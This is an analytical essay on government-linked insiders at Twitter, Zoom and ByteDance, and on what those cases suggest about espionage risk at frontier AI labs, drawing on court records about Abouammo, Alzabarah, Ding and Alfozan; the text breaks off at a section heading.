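# What state-placed insiders at social media firms imply for the security of frontier AI labs

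## The platform cases and the argument drawn from them

Social media and communications companies keep private information about hundreds of millions of people, and several governments have obtained some of it through company employees or are accused of doing so. In the best-documented case, a San Francisco jury in 2022 convicted a former manager at Twitter (now X) of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must also give employees access to things a foreign government might want, including the AI models themselves. How well the platform cases predict what AI companies face depends on what happened in each case, how strong the evidence is, and how similar the two kinds of company are.

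### Terms

In the narrower of its two current senses, an *insider* is someone who misuses access that an employer gave them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on personnel security, defines a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's national authority for personnel security long used a similar definition: someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. In 2023 the authority widened its definition to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, which makes every employee an insider. The narrow sense suits a discussion of espionage better because it picks out the few people who do harm.

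A *state-placed insider* is an insider who serves a foreign government, whether that government recruited an existing employee, got its own candidate hired or forced someone to cooperate. Martin and Mercer judge that insiders directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile intelligence service, can do the most damage.

A *frontier AI lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. *Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods and know-how for training and running models. Some are recorded in code and documents, and some are in researchers' memories. *User conversations* are the stored exchanges between users and a chatbot, and the account data attached to them. Of everything a lab holds, they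 are the most similar to what Twitter's employees could see.

### Abouammo and Alzabarah at Twitter

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in November 2013 as its media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. His job was to bring influential people onto the platform and act as their liaison, according to a federal appeals court's 2024 opinion, included in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). Saudi Arabia accounted for half of Twitter's users in the region, so dealing with Saudi officials was a normal part of his work. Public figures asked him to get their accounts verified or complained to him about impostors, and he passed on the requests that met Twitter's rules.

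Twitter gave managers like him a tool called Profile Viewer for this purpose, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (2022). An employee who typed in a username could see the account's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

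In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. The group included Bader Binasaker, the right-hand man of Mohammed bin Salman, who was then running his father's private office and is now crown prince. Binasaker first made a routine request, asking Abouammo to verify the prince's account. They met again in London that December, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, even though Twitter's rules barred gifts worth more than $100. Abouammo later tried to sell the watch for $42,000. At the London meeting they also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that tweeted about alleged corruption in the royal family.

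About a week later Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd in Twitter's systems. The account had more than a million followers, according to *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement in support of the charges. The complaint lists seven days between 12 December 2014 and 24 February 2015 on which Abouammo viewed the account's private details. In February he also viewed the email address behind @HSANATT, an account Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. Binasaker had written to him about both accounts.

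The money came in three transfers of $100,000. Binasaker sent the first in February 2015 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter that May, and the other transfers followed in July 2015 and January 2016. When he received the July payment, he wrote to ask whether Binasaker needed anything from Twitter.

Investigators never recovered the encrypted WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker. The trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had handed over a user's details, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence: the emails about the two accounts, the look-ups, the frequent calls, and Abouammo's admission that Binasaker had pressed him to open the accounts. Abouammo told the FBI that he had looked at @mujtahidd but passed nothing on, and that Binasaker had paid him for consulting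 after he left the company.

In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo on six counts and acquitted him on five. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* page lists guilty verdicts for acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire fraud, two counts of money laundering and falsifying a record. The five acquittals were all on other fraud counts.

A person commits the agent offence by acting under the direction or control of a foreign government or official without first notifying the US Attorney General. Prosecutors need not prove that the person delivered secrets. On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker, who ran the prince's charitable foundation, held no government post. The judges replied that the evidence of an agreement to act for the kingdom itself was sufficient, "if not overwhelming". The verdict on this count therefore establishes that Abouammo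 worked under Saudi direction, but it is only an inference, though a strong one, that the dissidents' details reached Riyadh.

Ali Alzabarah's breach, the larger of the two, has never come to trial. Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had studied computer science in the United States on a Saudi scholarship, joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, helping to keep the service running. Abouammo introduced him to Binasaker. On 14 May 2015 Alzabarah flew to Washington and back, telling his wife that the prince's office had requested the trip. A week later he began accessing users' accounts.

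He viewed the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November 2015, according to Wu, including about 5,500 on a single day in June, possibly by bulk search. The accounts included at least 33 usernames about which Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency disclosure requests, which governments can use to ask for user data when somebody's life is in danger. He kept looking up users during a month's leave in Saudi Arabia.

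The case against Alzabarah includes documentary evidence of a kind that the case against Abouammo lacks. Wu wrote that Alzabarah accessed four users' accounts within half an hour on 6 June 2015, and that Binasaker saved a note about the same four users in his own email account later that day. One entry gave a user's approximate age, IP address and latest login. Another described a careful user who normally hid his connection but had failed to do so once, twelve days earlier. Saudi Arabia had made no disclosure request for two of the four users, and the login time in the first entry was later than Twitter's official reply about that user, so at least part of the note must have come from outside the official disclosure process.

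Wu described no bank transfer to Alzabarah. She quoted notes from his Apple account in which he wondered about a reward and wished for a permanent position, and she reported that within a month of leaving America he had an email address at Binasaker's foundation. When Twitter confronted him on 2 December 2015, he admitted accessing accounts without authorisation and said he had done it out of curiosity. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. A grand jury indicted him in November 2019, along with Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media company and allegedly served as go-between. The charges against both men remain allegations.

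At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified about her brother, a Red Cross aid worker in Saudi Arabia who had tweeted satire about the government. She said he had been detained, held in solitary confinement, given electric shocks and beaten because of his account. He has since disappeared. The appeals court repeated her testimony but did not connect his account to either of the two that Abouammo is known to have accessed. Her testimony is better evidence of what can happen to a Saudi critic who loses anonymity than of what Abouammo supplied.

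### The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026

Abouammo's case reached the Supreme Court over an invoice. In October 2018, two FBI agents from the San Francisco office visited his Seattle home and asked for paperwork to support his story about consulting. He went upstairs and emailed them an invoice for $100,000, which the file's metadata showed he had created while they waited downstairs. Prosecutors tried this falsification count in San Francisco with all the others, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison.

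The appeals court upheld every conviction in December 2024 but threw out the sentence because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). At the new hearing he received time served and two years of supervised release (Collins, *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand*, 2026). The case then went to the Supreme Court on the narrow question of whether a California jury could try a man for forging a document in Washington State.

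The appeals court had allowed the count to be tried in northern California. It reasoned that the offence requires an intent to obstruct an investigation, so the place where the investigation was under way counts as one of the places of the crime. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, ruling that the trial on that count belonged in Seattle. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the crime "is complete upon falsification", as quoted in *SCOTUS* (2026), a summary on the federal public defenders' website. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) quotes her as adding that any effects in northern California "were not elements of his crime".

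The Court did not review the other five convictions, so the jury's finding that Abouammo acted as a Saudi agent stands. The Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, a Reuters report, notes that the ruling left the foreign-agent and fraud counts alone. (It mentions two transfers of $100,000, where the court papers list three.) The formal judgment, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026), returned the case to the appeals court for further proceedings, which appears to be the latest step. Prosecutors might still retry the falsification count over the invoice in Seattle, since the Court held in 2023, in a case that Collins describes, that a trial in the wrong district does not rule out a second one in the right place.

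### Zatko's claims, the Zoom charges and ByteDance

Peiter Zatko led security at Twitter from 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent a whistleblower complaint to the Justice Department and two regulators. He alleged that Twitter had tolerated, or been complicit in, foreign governments' efforts to exploit its staff, and that it had foreign agents on its payroll. The trial judge summarised these allegations when he refused Abouammo's request for a new trial.

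Zatko named a country in two of his claims. He said that the Indian government had made Twitter hire at least one government agent, whose job gave access to sensitive data. He also told the Senate Judiciary Committee under oath in September 2022 that, shortly before Twitter dismissed him, he had learned of a warning to the company that an agent of China's Ministry of State Security was on its payroll. This second claim is hearsay, because he heard about the warning from others who had received it. Twitter replied that his account was inaccurate and that it had dismissed him for poor performance. No court has tested either claim.

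In December 2020, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China, with conspiracy to commit interstate harassment and conspiracy to unlawfully transfer means of identification. Jin's job included handling requests from Chinese police and intelligence services. Prosecutors allege that he gave officials information about users and meetings. They also allege that in May and June 2020 he helped shut down at least four online commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, using fabricated evidence that the hosts had broken Zoom's rules. In 2023, prosecutors added officers of China's Ministry of Public Security as defendants. Jin is not in US custody and has not answered the charges in court. Zoom fired him and said he had violated its policies.

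The Zoom allegations differ from the Twitter ones in two ways. Jin's job included answering Chinese officials, and he did it from China, where the government could reach him at any time. He also allegedly went beyond copying data and used Zoom's powers against its customers.

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained the TikTok data of two journalists who covered the company, and of some people connected with them. The employees were looking for the source of leaks to the press and hoped that IP addresses would show which colleagues had been near the reporters. Four people lost their jobs, two in China and two in the United States. The motive on record was corporate, and nobody has shown that a government asked for the data or received it.

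### The argument

People who warn about spies in AI labs reach readily for these cases. US prosecutors reportedly did so too, in a 2026 filing about Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer suspected of spying, whose lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*. The reasoning behind the comparison usually stays implicit. The following version is a reconstruction and does not come from any one advocate:

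1. Foreign governments have obtained data from platforms through the platforms' employees.
2. Three conditions made this possible: an employee whom the government could recruit, a job that gave the employee access to what the government wanted, and a government able to use it.
3. Frontier AI labs meet the same three conditions.
4. So frontier AI labs face the same threat.
5. So measures that curb the threat at platforms will curb it at labs.

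The historical premise needs only one true instance, and the Twitter records supply a persuasive one, although the best piece of evidence, Binasaker's note about the four users, comes from the case that has not gone to trial. The evidence for the plural "governments" is weaker. Saudi Arabia is the only state whose involvement a court has established. The evidence on China consists of the untried Zoom charges and Zatko's second-hand report, and the evidence on India is Zatko's claim, which Twitter disputes. The ByteDance case does not support the premise, but it shows how easily staff can use routine access against particular people.

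Causes are harder to infer from these cases, which were selected because something went wrong. They can't show how often the three conditions are present and nothing happens. Many Twitter employees had access to user data, and the public record names two who are accused of using it for a foreign state. Nobody has published a count of the employees whom governments approached and who refused. The conditions may well be necessary for this sort of theft, but they give a security team little basis for estimating how likely it is in a given year.

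The list of conditions also seems to omit a legitimate reason for contact with foreign officials. Abouammo and Jin both held jobs that required such contact, so the first approaches, which included an office tour, a request to verify an account and a question from the police, looked like ordinary business. Alzabarah had no such role, but he met Binasaker through a colleague who did. If having a legitimate reason for contact helped make recruitment possible, the parallel is closest for lab employees who deal with governments or large foreign customers, and for the colleagues they can introduce. It is weaker for researchers who meet no officials, although a government could reach them in other ways.

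The term "job access" also needs qualifying. Wu wrote that neither man's duties included a need to see users' private information, but the trial judge found that Twitter gave Profile Viewer to partnership managers so that they could assess verification requests and complaints. Both sources agree that Alzabarah had no business reason to open individual accounts, and a Twitter security engineer told the FBI that he may have kept an old permission. They disagree about Abouammo, a partnership manager. If the tool served his job, a rule that gives people only the access their work requires would have stopped Alzabarah but might have left Abouammo's access intact.

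The premise that AI labs meet the same conditions may be true of some things a government might want and not of others. A security service can use an email address or a login time as soon as it arrives, and user conversations are similar. A government would get little use from model weights without the computers to run them, or from algorithmic secrets without people who can apply them.

The phrase "the same threat" then covers three claims of very different strength. The first is that governments will try the same methods on lab employees, which is easy to believe. The second is that they will succeed about as often, but the platform cases provide no success rate. The third is that success would do comparable damage, which depends on what the insider takes.

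The argument's move from the platform cases to countermeasures assumes that some measures curbed the threat at platforms, but the evidence for this is thin and partly contradictory. Wu stated in 2019 that Twitter had tightened its controls since December 2015 so that only people whose duties required it could access user information. Zatko, who joined Twitter in 2020, alleged that insider threats there went "virtually unmonitored". The new controls may have been narrower than Wu's statement suggests, they may have lapsed, or Zatko may have exaggerated. Even a control proven to work against look-ups in a user database might do nothing to stop a researcher from leaving with a training method in his memory.

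## Who counts as a state's insider, and what moves them

The argument's first condition was an employee whom the government could recruit. But governments can get help from a company's staff in other ways, and some employees take secrets before any government asks. These differences matter for prevention, because a company that screens applicants carefully may still lose secrets to someone it has trusted for years. They also matter for comparing social media firms with AI labs, because the two best-documented cases at AI companies don't look much like Abouammo's.

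### Four types of insider

A *recruited insider* is an employee whom a government wins over after the employer has hired them. The evidence for recruitment is that the person took the job, then met an official or a go-between, and then started doing something new, usually in the hope of a reward. A request for particular information, or a payment on delivery, would be nearly conclusive. Abouammo fits this type because he had worked at Twitter for about seven months when he met Binasaker, and the look-ups and payments came later. Alzabarah allegedly went through the same stages faster. He already had a tie to the kingdom through his Saudi scholarship, but he met Binasaker only after joining Twitter.

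A *placed insider* is someone a government gets hired, either by pressing the employer or by sending an applicant. Evidence of placement dates from before the person's first day of work and can include an official's demand that the company hire them, an instruction to apply, or a false identity that investigators can trace to a government. Zatko's claim about India fits this type, because he said the government had made Twitter hire its agent. His claim about a Chinese agent on the payroll can't be assigned to one type, because the warning he described doesn't establish whether the Ministry of State Security sent that person to Twitter or approached them later.

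A *compelled insider* is an employee who acts under legal orders or threats from a government. The best proof would be the order or threat itself, such as a police summons or a message about a relative. Jin, the Zoom employee in China, is the closest example. But prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which implies that he agreed to take part, and an employee may send the same file out of fear or willingly. Jin's location shows that the government could compel him, but not that it needed to. His case has not reached trial.

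A *self-starting insider* takes secrets without being asked and may then offer them to a government or a government-backed firm. None of the platform cases is like this, perhaps because a Twitter employee had little reason to collect an anonymous critic's phone number before a buyer appeared. The number is valuable to the government he criticises but nearly worthless to anyone else. The design of an AI computing system, by contrast, has commercial buyers, and an engineer could also use it to start a company. Self-starters are therefore likely to make up a larger share of insiders at AI companies than at platforms.

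An employee who steals on his own initiative misuses his access from the first file he copies, but he begins to serve a state only if he gives the material to a government or starts taking things at its request. Until then he is an ordinary thief, even if a foreign power could use what he took. The ByteDance employees who tracked journalists also fall outside the category because, as far as anyone has shown, they were working for their employer.

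Under American law, economic espionage does not require direction or control by a government, unlike the foreign-agent offence in Abouammo's case. Prosecutors must show that a person stole a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the intended beneficiary separates economic espionage from ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors could in principle prove espionage even if nobody in the foreign government knew of the thief, so a conviction would not show that a government had recruited anyone.

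### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer, where he worked on the data centres used to train AI models. He uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the indictment as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial ran to over 2,000 pages. The files concerned the infrastructure for training models, and published descriptions of them do not mention model weights.

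Ding was meanwhile building a second career in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he visited the company late that year and began joining investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that cited experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card several times to make it look like he was at the office.

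Late in 2023 Ding also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai meant to attract experts from abroad. He wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The application was the prosecution's clearest link between him and the Chinese state.

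In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Ding's lawyers had argued there was no evidence that he meant to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government. One of them, Grant Fondo, told the jury that "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

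In June Judge Vince Chhabria refused to throw out the theft verdicts, but he put off deciding whether Ding had also intended to benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his order, which cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. On 20 August, less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He found that no rational jury could conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding had known or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

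The judge's decision depended on when Ding acted. Ding applied to the talent plan and circulated the Zhisuan document months after he stopped uploading files. At a hearing, the judge said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. The judge also wrote that nothing at trial indicated Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports.

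No court has found that a state directed Ding, and prosecutors did not have to prove that one had. The jury found that he intended to benefit a state, but the judge set that finding aside, leaving only the convictions for theft. Ding also appears to have started on his own initiative, since his first upload came only a few weeks before the earliest reported talks with Rongshu. The talks may have begun earlier than anyone has documented, but Rongshu was a company, and nobody proved that it was acting for Beijing. Ding is therefore best described as a self-starting insider who later sought state support.

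The Justice Department took a broader view of what it means to serve a state. A senior official said after the verdict that Ding had pursued ventures aligned with the Chinese government, and prosecutors argued that he meant to help entities under its control develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. A security team might reasonably share this concern, since Google's designs could have reached the Chinese state through Zhisuan whatever Ding intended when he copied them. The acquittal matters more for counting state-placed insiders, because until August Ding looked like the best proof that a foreign government's interests were behind a theft of AI secrets.

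On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000. The sentence also included a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions punish the theft of trade secrets and do not reinstate the finding about his intent.

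### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The OpenAI case has not been tried, and the two sides dispute nearly everything about what it means. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with a degree from MIT, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. He had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and was applying for citizenship. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and also an investment partner at Raed Ventures, a fund based in Riyadh, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Financial Times.

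On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there, according to the criminal complaint as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket, and OpenAI dismissed him. Senior officials presented the arrest as a national security matter, but the only charge, confirmed by a grand jury on 27 October, is intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years.

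Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set the trial for 20 January 2027. Alfozan's lawyers have since said they will seek a delay.

Prosecutors say his laptop held more than 160 hours of audio, including dozens of meetings recorded over three weeks in September. At least one was between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he used AI to make transcripts, sorted the recordings by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). His phone allegedly contained photographs of a confidential partnership document.

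If these allegations are true, Alfozan was an insider, because he used the access that came with his job to listen to meetings his employer had excluded him from. The evidence that he did so for Saudi Arabia is much weaker and consists mainly of contacts and searches. In August and September he was allegedly in touch with people at the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He allegedly looked for internal messages about ministry officials' visit to OpenAI on 9 September. Investigators also reported that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs".

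The most suggestive material is a series of WhatsApp messages from 2025 and 2026 between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family whom prosecutors did not name. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, repeatedly tried to recruit him for it and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan answered "100", according to Hindustan Times (2026). Prosecutors took the reply to mean he fully agreed.

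Prosecutors did not allege that the royal had told Alfozan to plant the recorder or steal information, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant's contacts with Saudi prince* (2026). The messages may count against the idea that Alfozan was a recruited insider. An intelligence officer with a source inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay there, but the royal kept asking when he would leave, as someone who wanted to hire an engineer would. The messages don't rule out spying, since another official could have given Alfozan other instructions, but prosecutors haven't presented any in public.

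In October, prosecutors left the motive open. They wrote that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. His lawyers say he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that the electronics found in his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box. Some of the contacts have an obvious innocent explanation. As the only Saudi at OpenAI and a partner in a Riyadh fund, he would be expected to know Saudi officials and take an interest in their visits.

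The alleged recordings are harder to explain as tinkering. Prosecutors say he encrypted the recorder's memory card and used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build the device. Someone testing a gadget has little reason to hide it in a room he isn't allowed to enter, and even less to sort the recordings by subject. If prosecutors can prove these details, they will have shown that he wanted secrecy and cared about what people said in the meetings, but not who else, if anyone, was meant to hear the recordings. Uploading files to Dropbox could be a way to pass them on or to keep a backup.

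The Saudi authorities' actions after the arrest are weaker evidence that Alfozan was an agent than the first reports implied. His wife and baby left the country on 10 October on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the official, a naval officer, was the wife's brother-in-law. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay whatever bail the court set, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, likened to a blank cheque. It also promised not to give Alfozan travel documents. A government might do this for an agent or for a well-connected citizen in trouble abroad.

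Tse refused bail on 19 October and granted it on 24 November, on a $1 million bond. In the week before the second hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But at the hearing, one prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and that there were 540 recordings from one device. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse replied, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, adding, "The government doesn't have that."

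A bail ruling decides only whether a defendant may wait for trial at home, and prosecutors say their investigation is unfinished. According to the defence's release motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors conceded only that they had found "no new evidence" for the theories about trade secrets and Saudi Arabia. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer responded that he had fully complied with his release conditions.

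OpenAI has said it has no indications of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. The statement is reassuring about the assets that get the most attention, but OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people, and the statement doesn't cover what executives say to each other. The conference room was used for discussing unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, so someone could get a good deal of valuable information from those meetings without accessing a model.

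The public evidence isn't enough to classify Alfozan with any confidence. If the allegations hold up, he fits the self-starting type better than the recruited type, because prosecutors have described an ambitious man with Saudi prospects but have not described anyone asking him to act. A single message from an official asking him for a recording would make the recruited type the better fit.

### Money and ambition

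A bribe of the size that worked at Twitter would look small to an engineer paid what Alfozan reportedly earned at OpenAI. Abouammo received a watch, and $300,000 from Binasaker in three transfers. Alfozan's base salary was reportedly $385,000 a year, so he would have earned $300,000 in about nine months, before allowing for a decade of inflation. He also received $2.2 million in equity when he joined, according to a CBS News report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Инженерът на OpenAI, обвинен в шпионаж, поддържал контакт със саудитска кралска особа*.

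High pay should therefore offer some protection, because it removes one common reason for taking a bribe, a shortage of money, and gives an employee more to lose. But it mostly raises the price of a bribe, and the governments that want AI secrets can afford to pay more. Saudi Arabia's offer to cover Alfozan's bail, which Tse called "possibly limitless", gives some idea of how much a state can spend on one person.

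A drawback of equity is that it may keep some employees at a lab after their loyalties have shifted to a competitor. Companies usually grant it on condition that the employee stays for a set period, after which the shares *vest*, or become the employee's to keep. Alfozan allegedly told the royal in May that he wouldn't leave until his stock vested. In October, according to prosecutors, he wrote to a member of the royal family about joining Echelon, an AI startup founded by a Saudi prince, after OpenAI had listed its shares on the stock market. If that account is right, his equity kept him at OpenAI, where he still had access, for months after he had decided to move on. The alleged recordings date from those months.

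The insiders also wanted things a salary couldn't give them. Alzabarah's notes mentioned both a reward and a permanent position. Ding had a well-paid job at Google and wanted to run a company, first as Rongshu's chief technology officer and then as head of Zhisuan. Alfozan, if prosecutors are right, was thinking of joining a Saudi prince's AI startup. He was also applying to a leadership programme at the Misk Foundation in Riyadh. Ambition appears in all three cases, two of which are still unproven, and more consistently than money does. Google could have paid Ding more, but it was unlikely to put him in charge of a national computing platform.

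These cases are too few to estimate how much pay matters. A useful comparison would need to show how many people were approached, and how many refused, at different levels of pay.

### Loyalty and fear

Loyalty is harder to establish than payment because it leaves no bank records and people have many reasons to profess it. Alfozan's "100" is one word in a private chat with someone who was offering him work. Many engineers abroad would agree that their home country needs them more than California does, and most of them will never spy for it. Ding promised to raise China's computing infrastructure to an international level in an application for state support, where applicants have good reason to sound patriotic. Chhabria's ruling is a useful model because he asked whether Ding had helping China in mind when he took the files, not whether Ding had ever expressed a wish to help.

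Loyalty and ambition are hard to separate in practice. A government spending heavily on AI can offer an expatriate engineer a bigger job than he has now and truthfully tell him that he would be serving his country. Alfozan himself may not know which motive mattered more, and prosecutors in his case have not tried to say.

Fear for relatives is the motive with the least direct evidence. Abouammo, Ding and Alfozan do not claim in their reported defences that a government threatened their families. A defendant would naturally mention such a threat in court, so its absence is weak evidence that none was made. It is only weak evidence because an employee who has been threatened may stay quiet to protect his relatives, and because most cases that reach an American court involve people who were living in America. Abouammo, who had accepted a watch, did tell investigators that Binasaker had pressed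 him to open accounts, but that is different from a threat to his parents. Jin might have had the most to fear, and he has never given his side in an American court.

Little can be inferred from family ties alone, because a loyal employee could have the same ones. Alfozan's extended family lives in Saudi Arabia, and his wife and son went there after the arrest. Prosecutors used these facts to argue that he might flee. The Saudi government could also have used these ties to pressure him, but nobody has alleged that it did.

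### Open recruitment by state AI projects

A government that wants an engineer's knowledge can offer him a job. The royal's messages to Alfozan were, on their face, an attempt to do that. Rongshu's offer to Ding was too, although nobody proved that the state was behind it. The Shanghai talent plan existed to bring experts to China with money and investment. Changing employers is legal, and an engineer takes his skill and memory with him. He may not take his old employer's documents or disclose its trade secrets, but a secret method can be hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise once both are in his head.

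A government can lawfully get some of what a spy at an AI lab could supply by hiring people who have worked there. Hiring works best for algorithmic secrets, or at least for the general know-how around them. It doesn't work for model weights or user conversations, which an employee can't legally take along. Social media platforms offered no equivalent. Saudi Arabia could not have lawfully learned who ran @mujtahidd by hiring a former Twitter manager. Its lawful route was a disclosure request, which Twitter could refuse.

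This weakens the inference from the platform cases to AI labs. For a state that mainly wants to learn how to train models, hiring engineers is cheaper and safer than running an agent, so some of the effort that went into espionage at Twitter may go into hiring instead. But a spy who stays in place keeps hearing about new work, while a hired engineer's knowledge starts to go out of date the day he leaves the lab.

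Open recruitment can also lead to theft that nobody ordered. An employee who expects to join a rival project has a reason to bring something useful with him. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. Lawful job offers from a state-backed company could therefore increase the number of insiders who steal on their own initiative, even if no intelligence officer is involved.

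### Reports of approaches to lab staff

Other reported approaches to people at AI labs sound more like traditional espionage. They include friendships and romances staged to gain someone's confidence, and applicants who use false identities to get hired. The staged relationships would produce recruited insiders. An applicant with a false identity is a placed insider if a government sent him, but he may only want a salary, and the employer can't tell which from the forged documents alone.

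No one knows how common any of this is. The people who describe staged friendships and romances mostly do so anonymously, which is understandable but makes their stories almost impossible to check. Counts of suspicious applicants often come from security firms that sell protection against them. These firms see more attempts than most employers do, but they benefit from reporting large numbers. The counts also don't measure how many applicants were hired or how many secrets were taken.

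Anthropic's share-offering disclosure also addresses job applicants using false identities and pressure on staff. A company that sells shares can be sued over risks it failed to mention but faces little penalty for listing too many, so these disclosures tend to include many things that may never happen. This one is therefore poor evidence of how often these risks occur, though it is good evidence that Anthropic thinks them worth naming.

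The messages to Alfozan are more informative than most of these accounts because they have dates and wording, and a court may yet examine them. In them, a member of a ruling family persistently offers a job, over an ordinary messaging app, to an engineer who was free to accept it.

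## What employees can reach at a platform and at an AI lab

The second condition in the argument was that the employee's job gave access to what the government wanted. At Twitter, that meant permission to open records in a database. Employees of AI labs have similar permissions, but they also learn a great deal from reading colleagues' code and sitting in meetings, and a lab can't use database permissions to control what they remember.

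### Lookups at Twitter

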